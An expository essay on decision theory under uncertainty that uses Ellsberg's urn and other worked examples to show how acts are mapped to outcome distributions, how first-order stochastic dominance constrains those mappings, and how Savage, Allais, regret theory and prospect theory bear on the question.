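# Evaluating uncertain acts through the outcome distributions they induce, and the role of first-order stochastic dominance

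## Acts, outcome distributions and first-order stochastic dominance

Decision theory under uncertainty studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they cannot know what will result from their choices. A *state* is one full way the world may turn out. An *outcome* is a sum of money. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. For example, a fire insurance policy costs its owner the premium in states where the house doesn't burn, and pays the claim minus the premium in states where it does. A *preference* ranks acts. Theorists usually require it to be complete, meaning that it ranks any two acts relative to each other, and transitive, meaning that someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.

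Leonard Savage built his 1954 theory of choice on acts of this kind. The expected-utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatised in the 1940s dealt with something simpler, probability distributions over outcomes with the probabilities fixed in advance. Because an act comes with no probabilities, many theories of choice first replace it with a single distribution over outcomes and then evaluate that distribution. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, call the rule for the first step an *act-to-distribution mapping*. Such a mapping assigns one distribution to every act, but its definition does not specify where the distribution comes from. A mapping may therefore be sensible or absurd, and we need a standard to tell which. First-order stochastic dominance, a minimal test of when one distribution is better than another, provides much of that standard.

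### Risk, ambiguity and an urn

The difficulty of the first step depends on what the person knows. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", which numerical probabilities can represent, from a kind of uncertainty that they cannot. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) define pure risk as the case where a person can identify a unique probability measure over the states, whether from personal belief or from statistical inference, and ambiguity as the case where the person cannot. Risk in this sense does not require objective probabilities.

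In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) linked ambiguity to the amount, type, reliability and consistency of a person's information. These determine the person's confidence in any estimate of likelihoods. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when information is plentiful, if the evidence conflicts. Ellsberg expected it to be high for the results of research and development, the performance of a new president, or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

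The running example here is Van Oosten and Wang's variant of Ellsberg's urn, his best-known illustration. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. (Ellsberg used black balls instead of blue, and prizes of $100.) A person must rank four bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | $4 | $0 | $0 |
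| B | $0 | $6 | $0 |
| Y | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| C | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The colours are the states and the bets are acts. R and C involve only risk, since red has a chance of 30/90, or 1/3, and C pays $1 whatever happens. B and Y are ambiguous. The urn may hold any number of blue balls from 0 to 60, so there are 61 possible compositions, and the chance that B wins ranges from 0 to 2/3. As Ellsberg pointed out, this is still not complete ignorance. A person facing the urn can rule out every distribution in which red has a chance other than 1/3, but lacks a good reason to settle on one of those that remain.

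### When one distribution is better than another

A *survival function* S completely describes a distribution by giving, for each amount x, the probability S(x) of receiving more than x. For bet R, S(x) is 1 at every negative amount, 1/3 from $0 up to just below $4, and 0 from $4 onwards. The *quantile function* q contains the same information with the axes exchanged. For each level α between 0 and 1, q(α) is the lowest amount beyond which S(x) stays below 1 − α. For R, q(0.5), which is a median, is $0, and q(0.9) is $4. In finance, q(α) is called value-at-risk.

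One distribution has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding every amount. This is weaker than *statewise dominance*, which holds between acts when one pays at least as much as the other in every state. To see the difference, suppose that four states are equally likely.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
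| X | $4 | $4 | $2 | $0 |
| Y | $0 | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| X rearranged | $0 | $2 | $4 | $4 |

X does not dominate Y statewise, because Y pays more in state 4, but the distribution of X dominates the distribution of Y. The four statements below are equivalent, so any of them can define first-order dominance.

| Statement | In the example |
|---|---|
| The survival function is at least as high at every amount | The chance of more than $0 is 3/4 for both acts; the chance of more than $2 is 1/2 for X and 1/4 for Y |
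| Every quantile is at least as high | In rising order, X pays $0, $2, $4, $4 and Y pays $0, $2, $2, $4 |
| Expected utility is at least as high for every increasing utility function u | X exceeds Y by ¼[u(4) − u(2)], which is never negative |
| Two acts exist with these distributions, one statewise above the other | "X rearranged" has the distribution of X and pays at least as much as Y in every state |

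The first two lines are equivalent because the quantile function comes from inverting the survival function. Van Oosten and Wang define dominance by quantiles in their 2025 paper and by survival functions in their 2026 one. The other implications take a little more work, and the MIT lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* (2010) give a short proof. Suppose first that the survival condition fails at some amount. A utility function equal to 1 above that amount and 0 elsewhere has an expected value equal to the survival probability at that amount. A person with this utility function therefore prefers the supposedly dominated distribution, so not all increasing utilities favor the supposedly dominant one.

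For the other direction, the proof constructs the two acts. Let F be the cumulative distribution function (the probability of receiving x or less) of the better lottery and G that of the worse one, and suppose for simplicity that both are continuous and strictly increasing. The first act is a lottery with distribution G. Whenever it pays x, the second act pays F⁻¹(G(x)), the amount whose rank in the better distribution matches the rank of x in the worse one. Dominance guarantees that this amount is never below x, and a line of algebra confirms that its distribution is F. The second act's expected utility is therefore at least as high for any utility function that never decreases with money.

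*Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook by Thomas Sargent and John Stachurski, illustrates the same construction with coin flips. The distribution of the number of heads in 18 flips of a fair coin clearly ought to count as larger than the distribution for 10 flips. But if the two counts come from separate experiments, the 10 flips may produce eight heads and the 18 flips only six. Both counts can instead come from a single run of 18 flips, with the first count covering only the first 10. Each count then keeps its distribution, and the second can never fall below the first.

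First-order dominance ranks one distribution above another only when everyone who prefers more to less and maximises expected utility would agree, so it leaves many pairs unranked. *Betting on Bets* (2026), a paper on statistical tests for dominance, describes it as a partial order in which two distributions are incomparable whenever their cumulative curves cross. A dominating distribution always has at least as high a mean, but a higher mean does not establish dominance. For example, an even chance of $0 or $10 has a higher mean than a sure $4, but it gives only a 50% chance of getting more than $3, while the sure $4 gives a 100% chance.

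*Second-order stochastic dominance* requires agreement only among utility functions that are both increasing and concave, as *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) sets out, so it ranks more pairs of distributions than first-order dominance does. Concavity means that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, which is how expected-utility theory represents aversion to risk. A sure $2 dominates an even chance of $0 or $4 in the second order but not in the first. The MIT notes show that when two distributions have the same mean, the first dominates the second in the second order exactly when the second is a mean-preserving spread of the first, meaning that it can be obtained by adding noise with an expected value of zero to each realisation of the first.

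### From a bet to a distribution to a value

The second step of the procedure uses a rule that gives every distribution a number, which Van Oosten and Wang call a *statistic*. A statistic must respect first-order dominance, meaning that a dominating distribution never scores lower and a strictly dominating one scores higher. It must also satisfy a mild continuity requirement, that if a sequence of distributions converges while all their payoffs stay within common bounds, the scores converge too. Expected value is a statistic, and so is expected utility for any continuous and strictly increasing utility function.

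Scores on different utility scales are hard to compare, so it helps to convert them into money. The *certainty equivalent* of a distribution is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the distribution. Van Oosten and Wang prove that every preference that a statistic represents has exactly one way of assigning certainty equivalents. This is because every distribution lies between a sure amount that is too low and another that is too high, and as the sure amount rises continuously from one to the other, its score must at some point match the distribution's. Under expected utility, the certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose utility equals the expected utility.

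In the urn example, the distributions of R and C are known. Suppose the person's mapping gives B a winning probability of 0.25 and Y a winning probability of 0.28. The table shows the expected value and expected utility of the resulting distributions, with the square root of the payoff as the utility function.

| Bet | Distribution | Expected value | Expected square root | Certainty equivalent under square root |
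|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $6 with probability 0.25 | $1.50 | 0.612 | $0.38 |
| Y | $5 with probability 0.28 | $1.40 | 0.626 | $0.39 |
| R | $4 with probability 1/3 | $1.33 | 0.667 | $0.44 |
| C | $1 for certain | $1.00 | 1.000 | $1.00 |

Expected value ranks the bets B, Y, R, C, and square-root utility ranks them in the reverse order. The distributions are the same in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from the second step, the attitude to risk.

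If one bet dominated another, every statistic would have to rank them in the same order, but no bet in the table dominates another. Both utility functions are increasing and rank every pair of bets differently, which rules out first-order dominance. For example, the survival functions of Y and B cross at $5. For any amount from $0 up to just below $5, Y is more likely than B to pay more than that amount, but only B can pay more than $5. Both utility functions are also concave on these payoffs (a straight line counts as concave), which rules out second-order dominance too.

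The two winning probabilities add up to 0.53, but the chance that the ball is blue or yellow is 60/90, or about 0.67. No composition of the urn, and no single opinion about its composition, yields both 0.25 and 0.28. Van Oosten and Wang allow this deliberately. A sum below 2/3 may reflect a dislike of ambiguity, and a sum above 2/3 a liking for it. As a result, the probabilities in the distribution no longer represent belief alone. An observer who sees only the 0.25 cannot tell whether the person thinks blue balls are scarce or dislikes betting on an unknown number of them.

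When the mapping comes from a single probability measure over the states, the probability that an act yields a given outcome, or an outcome in a given range, is the measure of the set of states in which it does so. If the person believed that the urn held 25 blue balls, B would pay $6 with probability 25/90 and Y would pay $5 with probability 35/90, and these probabilities would sum to the required 2/3.

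### Three conditions on a mapping

Van Oosten and Wang propose three conditions that a reasonable mapping might meet.

The first is *monotonicity*, which requires that if one act pays at least as much as another in every state, its distribution first-order dominates the other's. For example, if bet B is changed to pay $1 instead of nothing on red and yellow, the new distribution must give at least as high a chance of exceeding any given amount as the old one. Because a statistic respects first-order dominance by definition, monotonicity ensures that a person who applies one to these distributions never ranks an act below another that it dominates statewise. Without monotonicity, the mapping may assign a worse distribution to the better act, and the person may then turn down free money.

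*Continuity* requires that if a sequence of acts with payoffs inside common bounds converges to a limit act in every state, the distributions of those acts converge to the distribution of the limit. Distributions converge when their survival functions converge at every amount where the limiting survival function has no jump. The exception for jumps is necessary. For example, bets that pay $6 plus a shrinking bonus on blue converge to B. Each bet has a positive chance of paying more than $6 and B has none, but in the limit this difference remains only at $6, where B's survival function jumps, so the distributions still converge.

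Continuity excludes, for example, an extremely cautious mapping that replaces every act with its lowest payoff, received for certain. Suppose that the state is a number between 0 and 1, and that the nth act in a sequence pays nothing when the number lies strictly between 0 and 1/n, and $1 otherwise. In any given state, every act from some point in the sequence on pays $1, so the limit act pays $1 in every state. The mapping assigns "$0 for certain" to every act in the sequence but "$1 for certain" to the limit, so it violates continuity, though it meets the other two conditions. This cannot happen with only the three states of the urn, because the lowest of three converging payoffs converges to the lowest of their limits.

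The last condition, *rescaling*, is the least obvious and the only one that Van Oosten and Wang think needs an argument. It requires that, for any continuous and strictly increasing utility function, two ways of getting from an act to a distribution over utilities give the same result. The first maps the act to a distribution over money and then converts the money into utility. The second converts the act's payoffs into utility and then maps the resulting act to a distribution. For bet B with square-root utility (extended below zero in any increasing way), the first method gives a utility of about 2.45 with probability 0.25. The second converts B into an act that pays about 2.45 on blue and 0 otherwise, and the mapping must again give blue a weight of 0.25.

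Some increasing function leaves $0 unchanged and sends $6 to $600, so the rescaling condition requires the mapping to assign the same winning probability to a $600 bet on blue as to a $6 bet on blue. A person who grows more pessimistic about the urn as the stakes rise violates this condition. Whether that is a mistake is debatable. The argument for the condition is that utility only relabels the outcomes, and relabelling should not change how likely anything is. Someone who thinks high stakes justify more caution about unknown odds can reply that the mapping reflects more than likelihood.

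A mapping may also fail the condition in a more technical way. Van Oosten and Wang consider one that averages the quantiles of an act under two probability measures. Suppose one measure gives blue a chance of 1/6 and the other a chance of 1/2. Averaging the quantiles of B yields $0 with probability 1/2, $3 with probability 1/3 and $6 with probability 1/6. The bet never pays $3, so the distribution contains an outcome that cannot occur. The result also depends on whether outcomes are converted to utilities before or after averaging. Taking the square root afterwards turns the $3 into about 1.73, while taking it beforehand and then averaging 0 with 2.45 gives about 1.22. The mapping still satisfies monotonicity and continuity, and only rescaling fails.

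Every mapping that comes from a single probability meets all three conditions, but the converse is false. Van Oosten and Wang prove that the conditions characterise a wider family of mappings, whose probabilities come from a capacity, a measure of events that need not be additive. A mapping in that family can give the figures of 0.25 and 0.28 for the urn. Which of the three conditions a proposed mapping meets is therefore a separate question from whether one probability over the states can produce it.

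## The distribution under a single subjective probability

If a person has a probability measure over the states, each payoff of an act has the probability of the states that yield it. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of his 1954 book, infers this measure from bets. He didn't want to define it by asking people how probable they find an event, because an answer that is never reflected in what a person does has no bearing on a theory of decision.

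In one of his examples, a man has taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox and is about to open them. We offer him a dollar if he names an egg that turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that only the dollar is at stake. If he names the brown egg, we can infer that he considers it more likely to be good than the white one.

### Savage's postulates

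Savage meant his postulates mainly as standards for checking one's own decisions for consistency, much as one uses logic, and only secondarily as predictions of behavior. The names below follow Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*.

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The preference is complete and transitive |
| Sure-thing principle | If two acts agree outside some event, changing their common payoffs there does not change their ranking |
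| Eventwise monotonicity | Putting a better outcome in place of a worse one on an event improves the act, unless the person treats the event as virtually impossible |
| Weak comparative probability | Whether the person would rather bet on A or on B does not depend on the size of the prize |
| Non-degeneracy | The person prefers some outcome to some other |
| Small-event continuity | If the person prefers one act to another, the states split into finitely many events so unlikely that changing either act on any one of them to a given outcome does not reverse the preference |

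Savage motivated the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is considering buying a property. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next presidential election, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win. He therefore buys without knowing who will win. Apart from the assumption that preferences form an ordering, Savage knew of no principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily.

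The postulates first give a ranking of events. Event A is ranked at least as probable as event B if the person is at least as willing to stake a prize on A as on B. Weak comparative probability ensures that the ranking is the same for every prize. Savage thought it would be unreasonable for the man in his egg example to change his guess because the prize had dropped from a dollar to a penny. Van Oosten and Wang's rescaling condition requires the same independence from stakes.

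The sure-thing principle then makes the ranking behave like a probability. Suppose that the person would rather bet on A than on B, and that we change both bets so that they also pay the prize if a third event D occurs, where D overlaps with neither A nor B. The two bets paid the same as each other on D before the change, and they still do, so the person must still prefer the first. "A or D" therefore ranks as more probable than "B or D", as it would if probabilities added up.

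Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that a ranking on a finite set of states can have all these properties even though no probability measure agrees with it. Small-event continuity rules this out. Savage defended the postulate with coin tosses. If you would rather bet on A than on B, you could surely choose a coin, not necessarily a fair one, and toss it so many times that you would still rather bet on A than on "B or this sequence of heads and tails", whichever sequence you picked. The postulate implies that, for any number n, the states can be split into n events that the person considers equally probable. To measure the probability of rain, we find the largest number of these events that are together no more probable than rain in the person's view, and divide it by n. If that number is 300 out of 1,000, the probability is at least 0.300 and less than 0.301. As n grows, the fraction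 converges to the person's probability of rain.

A drawback of this method, as Neth (2023) points out in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, is that small-event continuity can hold only if there are infinitely many states. It therefore fails for the three colours of the urn, unless the states also describe something like a long run of coin tosses.

Savage's measure is also additive only over finitely many events, which matters for the continuity condition on mappings. In the earlier example, each act pays nothing when a number between 0 and 1 falls below 1/n, and $1 otherwise. A finitely additive measure can give all these shrinking intervals the same positive probability, and then the distributions never approach "$1 for certain". To exclude this, we need additivity over infinite sequences of events, and Neth notes that one more axiom on preferences guarantees it.

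Savage stated explicitly that his kind of probability does not allow for optimism or pessimism. A pessimist who lowers the probability of whichever event a bet pays on would give rain and no rain probabilities that sum to less than 1, which additivity forbids. His derivation therefore cannot produce winning probabilities of 1/3 for red, 0.25 for blue and 0.28 for yellow.

### From equal distributions to expected utility

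Savage next proved that, among acts with finitely many payoffs, only the distribution matters. A fair die illustrates the idea.

| Act | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | Face 5 | Face 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 |
| G | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $1 |

F and G both pay each amount from $1 to $6 with probability 1/6. We can turn F into G by exchanging the payoffs on faces 1 and 2, then those on faces 2 and 3, and so on up to faces 5 and 6. Because the faces are equally probable, it shouldn't matter which of the two faces in an exchange carries the larger payoff, and the sure-thing principle lets us ignore the four faces that stay the same. Each of the five exchanges therefore leaves the person indifferent, so by transitivity the person is indifferent between F and G.

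The argument so far does not imply expected utility. To derive it, we need the sure-thing principle for all pairs of acts that agree on part of the states, not only for exchanges of two payoffs. Suppose a person prefers one distribution to another, and we mix each with the same third distribution by tossing a coin and awarding the third on tails. The two mixtures agree on tails, so the person must prefer the mixture that contains the preferred distribution. Economists call this *independence*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already shown how to derive expected utility from independence, and Savage adapted their proof. We fix a good outcome and a bad one. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the good one at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble on the other two. Independence guarantees that the utility of a distribution is the probability-weighted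 average of the utilities of its outcomes.

Many people's choices do not fit the result. We can describe the best-known example, from Maurice Allais (1953), as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| M | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| N | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

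Some people prefer K to L and also N to M. This violates the sure-thing principle, because K and L both pay $1 million on tickets 12 to 100, and replacing that amount with $0 turns K into M and L into N. As Neth argues, it would be odd to conclude that these people have no probabilities. They presumably use probabilities to choose.

### Probability without expected utility

Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, set out to derive beliefs from choices without assuming or implying expected utility. They dropped the sure-thing principle and strengthened Savage's postulate on comparative probability. Chew and Sagi (2005) give the exact statement of the stronger postulate in *Event Exchangeability*. It concerns two events, A and B, that do not overlap. If a person prefers getting the better of two prizes on A and the worse on B to the reverse, with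 the same payoffs in all other states either way, they must have the same preference for any other pair of better and worse prizes and any other shared payoffs in those states. Savage's weaker postulate covers only bets that pay the worse prize in all other states, and he needed the sure-thing principle to extend it to other cases.

The exchanges on the die require exactly the stronger postulate, but it does not constrain choices between the Allais lotteries, which do not differ by an exchange of two payoffs. A simple rule shows that Allais's pattern is now possible. The expected value of a lottery without losses is the area under its survival function. Suppose that a person instead values such a lottery by cubing the survival function and then taking the area. In millions of dollars, K then scores 1 and L scores 0.99³ + 4 × 0.1³, or about 0.97, while M scores about 0.001 and N 0.005. This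 person prefers K to L and N to M, evaluates lotteries only by their distributions, and respects dominance.

Machina and Schmeidler call a preference *probabilistically sophisticated* if it ranks acts only by their distributions under one subjective probability and respects first-order stochastic dominance. The definition concerns only choices, so a preference that someone builds from a set of probabilities can sometimes satisfy it. Chew and Sagi report the theorem that a preference is continuous and probabilistically sophisticated exactly when it satisfies the strengthened postulate together with ordering, eventwise monotonicity, non-degeneracy and small-event continuity.

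The definition includes dominance partly because it follows from eventwise monotonicity when only distributions matter. Monotonicity ranks an act at least as high as any act that it dominates statewise. This ranking then extends to all acts with the same two distributions, and every case of first-order dominance arises in this way. Dominance is also needed to infer from a preference for betting on A rather than B that a person considers A more probable, since this inference makes sense only if the person wants a higher chance of the better prize.

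### What remains without dominance

A person can evaluate acts solely by their outcome distributions and still violate dominance. Someone who scores an act by its mean payoff minus its variance would turn down a free 10% chance of $100, since the mean is 10 and the variance is 900. Such a person satisfies only a weaker property, indifference between any two acts with the same distribution. Chew and Sagi think this property is enough for probabilistic sophistication, and they derive it without assuming monotonicity or continuity.

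Chew and Sagi start from an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Two non-overlapping events are *exchangeable* if the person does not mind swapping the payoffs on them, whatever those payoffs are and whatever the act pays elsewhere. Chew and Sagi impose three conditions. First, of any two non-overlapping events, one must contain a part that is exchangeable with the other. Second, an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events can have each event exchangeable with the next only if the person regards them as virtually impossible. Third, if two events are exchangeable and one is enlarged by an event that the person does not regard as virtually impossible, the enlarged event must not be exchangeable with the other event or any part of it. These conditions hold exactly when there is a unique probability measure of the right kind under which exchangeable events are equally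 probable and acts with the same distribution are equally good. The person who subtracts the variance meets all three conditions.

An example from Simon Grant (1995) shows the limit of this approach. A mother must give an indivisible good to one of her two children, so there are only two outcomes. She likes to be fair, so if the first child gets the good with probability p, she values the act at p(1 − p). She thinks in probabilities, but she is indifferent to swapping the outcomes on an event of probability 0.6 and its complement, because p(1 − p) stays the same. Exchangeable events are therefore not always equally likely for her, and the condition about enlarged events fails. Grant accommodates her preferences by weakening monotonicity. In one of his two versions, if changing the outcome on a whole event is an improvement, changing it on only part of that event must be an improvement too.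 Chew and Sagi reply that the problem arises because there are just two outcomes. If the good is chocolate, or if there is a chance that neither child gets anything, the mother will probably care which of the two events the prize is assigned to.

Neth goes further and drops both dominance and completeness. One reason is that people sometimes choose dominated lotteries. In a study by Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), one lottery offered a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The other offered a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. The first dominates the second because it gives a 95% chance of at least $14 against 90%, an equal chance of at least $90, and a higher chance of $96. Most subjects chose the second. Neth's axioms restrict only bets with two prizes, where one prize is strictly better, but they still yield a unique probability measure.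 This measure describes the person's beliefs, and we can use it to compute a distribution for every act, but the person's choices may not depend on that distribution. Two acts with the same three payoffs and the same probabilities may rank differently.

### Ellsberg's choices contradict every probability

Allais's pattern is compatible with probabilistic sophistication, but Ellsberg's is not. Suppose every winning bet on Ellsberg's urn pays $100. People typically prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow".

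Suppose someone with these preferences ranks acts by their distributions under some measure P and respects dominance. If P(blue) were at least as high as P(red), the bet on blue would dominate the bet on red, and the person could not strictly prefer red. So P(red) is greater than P(blue). By the same reasoning, P(blue or yellow) is greater than P(red or yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(blue) greater than P(red), which contradicts the first inequality.

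The argument needs no utility function, no assumption about attitudes to risk, and not even the fact that red has a chance of 1/3. It does need equal prizes and dominance. With $4 on red and $6 on blue, a preference for red may only mean that the person thinks blue a little less likely and dislikes risk. Without dominance, both of Ellsberg's choices are possible for a person who thinks that the urn holds 18 blue balls and 42 yellow ones, and who values a winning chance of p at p(1 − p), as Grant's mother does. Red then scores 0.22 against 0.16 for blue, and "blue or yellow" scores 0.22 against 0.16 for "red or yellow". But this person would also prefer an even chance of $100 to $100 for certain, and hardly anyone would accept such preferences as an explanation of people's choices with the urn.

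Grant and Quiggin (2005), in *Increasing uncertainty*, credit Ellsberg with first clearly identifying preferences that conflict with first-order dominance under every possible probability. Ellsberg described these choices as deliberate and orderly, not mistaken, and thought that many reasonable people would neither obey Savage's postulates here nor wish to. Kopylov quotes Ellsberg's informal survey of colleagues, in which Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the postulates or said they would, Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and others, including Savage himself, violated them "sadly but persistently".

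### Probabilities for some events only

One response is to keep a single probability but apply it only to events where the person seems to have one. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, identify these events using only preferences. In their test of an event T, the person chooses whether to have the better of two prizes on A or on B, where A and B are any two non-overlapping events outside T. T is unambiguous if changing the payoff on T never changes this choice, and if the complement of T passes the same test.

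Yellow fails the test in the urn example because the person would rather have the $100 on red than on blue when yellow pays nothing, but prefers it on blue when yellow pays $100. Red passes for someone who treats blue and yellow alike, because changing the payoff on red gives no reason to start favoring one of them. Results can differ between people, since someone who is indifferent to ambiguity makes no such reversals, and all the colours then count as unambiguous.

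The overlap of two unambiguous events can be ambiguous, so the unambiguous events do not form the kind of collection that Savage, and Machina and Schmeidler, assumed. Epstein and Zhang borrow an example of an urn with 100 balls in four colours, where red and blue together make up 50 balls and green and blue together also make up 50. "Red or blue" and "green or blue" each have a known chance of 1/2, but their overlap is blue, which may have any number of balls from 0 to 50. Savage assumed in his proof that the overlap of two events with probabilities also has a probability, so Epstein and Zhang needed a different proof. They require only that complements of unambiguous events, and unions of unambiguous events that do not overlap, are unambiguous too. Given further axioms, they show that the person is probabilistically sophisticated on the acts that depend only on unambiguous events.

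Kopylov objects that these closure properties do not follow from the definition without extra assumptions. He uses a weaker structure, which he calls a mosaic. It requires that the complement of any unambiguous event be unambiguous, and that when unambiguous events partition the set of states, the union of any two of them be unambiguous too. On a mosaic he recovers probabilistic sophistication under Epstein and Zhang's definition, and expected utility under Zhang's earlier, stricter definition, which also rules out Allais's pattern.

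These results make Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty precise, but they do not assign a distribution to every act. Bets R and C on the urn get distributions, while B and Y do not, and the axioms do not restrict how the person ranks B against Y. Kopylov counts this as an advantage because his results can be combined with any theory of ambiguous acts. Evaluating bet B therefore requires a further theory, which might give up additivity, use several probabilities, or let attitudes differ with the source of the uncertainty.

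### Regret

Even where the probabilities are beyond dispute, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden denied in *Regret Theory* (1982) that only the distribution matters. In their theory, a person compares an act's outcome in each state with the outcome the rejected act would have had in the same state, and gives large differences more than proportional weight.

In the fair-die example, choosing G over F gains $1 on each of five faces and loses $5 on the sixth. If a difference counts as its cube, the gains add up to 5 and the loss comes to 125, so the person prefers F, although the two distributions are identical. The person still prefers F if G pays an extra ten cents on every face. G's distribution then dominates F's, but the gains come to only about 7 and the loss to about 118.

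This departs from Savage's argument because transitivity fails. Each of the five exchanges that turn F into G sets a gain on one face against an equal loss on an equally likely face. These cancel, so a person with regret is indifferent to each exchange and yet prefers F to G. The preferences can also form a cycle. If we move the payoffs of G one more face along in the same way, the person likes the new act less than G, and six such moves starting from F lead back to F. Someone with these preferences would pay a penny for each of six trades and end up with the act they started with, which philosophers call a *money pump*.

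Loomes and Sugden did not think this shows that the person is irrational, and held that someone who expects to feel regret may reasonably take it into account. Savage had conceded that he could not really refute a person who knowingly kept intransitive preferences. He could only report that finding them in himself made him uncomfortable, much as finding contradictions among his beliefs would.

A common way to reconcile the two sides is to count regret as part of the outcome. Savage allowed a consequence to be anything that may happen to a person, so "$1, having just missed $6" could be a different outcome from "$1", and then F and G no longer have the same distribution. Neth, discussing people who enjoy the thrill of gambling, warns that such redescriptions could make the norms of decision theory trivial. Including regret also creates a problem for any mapping from acts to distributions,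 because the distribution of F then depends on which act the person turned down, so F has no single distribution.

### Opaque sweetening

Regret is a challenge even for acts that pay money, and philosophers have found another in outcomes that a person cannot fully rank. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone who prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A and B+, or between A+ and B. Neth's plausible example is the choice between becoming a doctor and becoming a rock star, where a person may think neither better and yet not find them exactly equal. Suppose that a fair coin toss determined which of two sealed envelopes holds a doctor's post and which holds a recording contract, and that the left envelope also contains $100.

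| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Doctor's post and $100 | Recording contract and $100 |
| Right | Recording contract | Doctor's post |

The left envelope gives the same chances of the two careers as the right one, plus $100, so it stochastically dominates the right one. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, the person has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, state the two principles that conflict here. *Stochastic Dominance* requires a person to prefer the gamble that gives the same chances of getting preferred outcomes. *Statewise Maximality* permits a person not to disprefer a gamble that is certain not to end in a dispreferred outcome. With money the principles cannot conflict, because an act that never pays less than another dominates it statewise, and therefore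 in distribution as well.

The argument for being free to take either envelope is that the person knows they would have no preference for the left one if they learned how the coin landed, whatever the result. It therefore seems strange that not knowing the result should oblige them to take the left one.

The argument for the left envelope uses a third envelope, which holds the doctor's post on heads and the recording contract on tails. The left envelope beats the third by $100 either way, and the third has the same distribution as the right. If acts with the same distribution are equally good, the left envelope must beat the right one too. Tarsney (2018) explains in *Exceeding Expectations* that the same kind of rearrangement is available whenever one option dominates another in distribution. The dispute therefore depends on whether the third envelope and the right one are equally good. Someone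 who reasons state by state will deny that they are, since on heads the third holds the post and the right holds the contract, and the person has never said that those are equal.

Bader (2018), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, sides with dominance even where outcomes are not comparable, as do Francis and Gustafsson. Francis and Gustafsson reject the argument from full information and another from the primacy of final outcomes. They base their own case on the sure-thing principle, which Allais's and Ellsberg's examples both challenge. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) sets the idea that one shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse against the requirement that preferences be transitive. Doody argues that intransitivity would still make things worse for people with incomplete preferences, who are already open to money pumps, because the money pump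 for transitivity is more serious. His *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds on Hare's puzzle to prove that no decision theory for people with incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that each seem plausible.

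## Distorting a known distribution

People respond unevenly to probabilities even when nobody disputes them. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts, and inferred from the choices what each gamble was worth to them. The median values were $14 for a 5% chance of $100, $36 for an even chance and $78 for a 95% chance.

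No utility function can account for the median answers. Set the utility of $0 at 0. If an even chance of $100 is worth $36, the utility of $36 is half that of $100, so the utility of $50 is more than half. The median student valued an even chance of $50 at $21, so the utility of $21 is more than a quarter of that of $100. But a 25% chance of $100 was worth $25, so the utility of $25 is exactly a quarter of that of $100, and the student would have to prefer $21 to $25.

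A curve w can turn probabilities into weights, much as a utility function turns money into utility. It rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the form w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), and their median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61.

| Probability | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |

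The curve is steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability matters less the further it is from impossibility or certainty.

### Why separate weights violate dominance

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's original prospect theory, from 1979, weights the probability of each outcome separately. A 10% chance of $100 dominates a gamble that gives a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. But if money counts at face value, the first scores 0.186 × 100, or 18.6, and the second scores 0.1316 × (100 + 99), or 26.2. The dominated gamble scores higher because the theory overweights small probabilities, and splitting one chance into two makes each smaller. It still scores higher, 15.1 to 10.7, under Tversky and Kahneman's estimated value function, which raises gains to the power 0.88.

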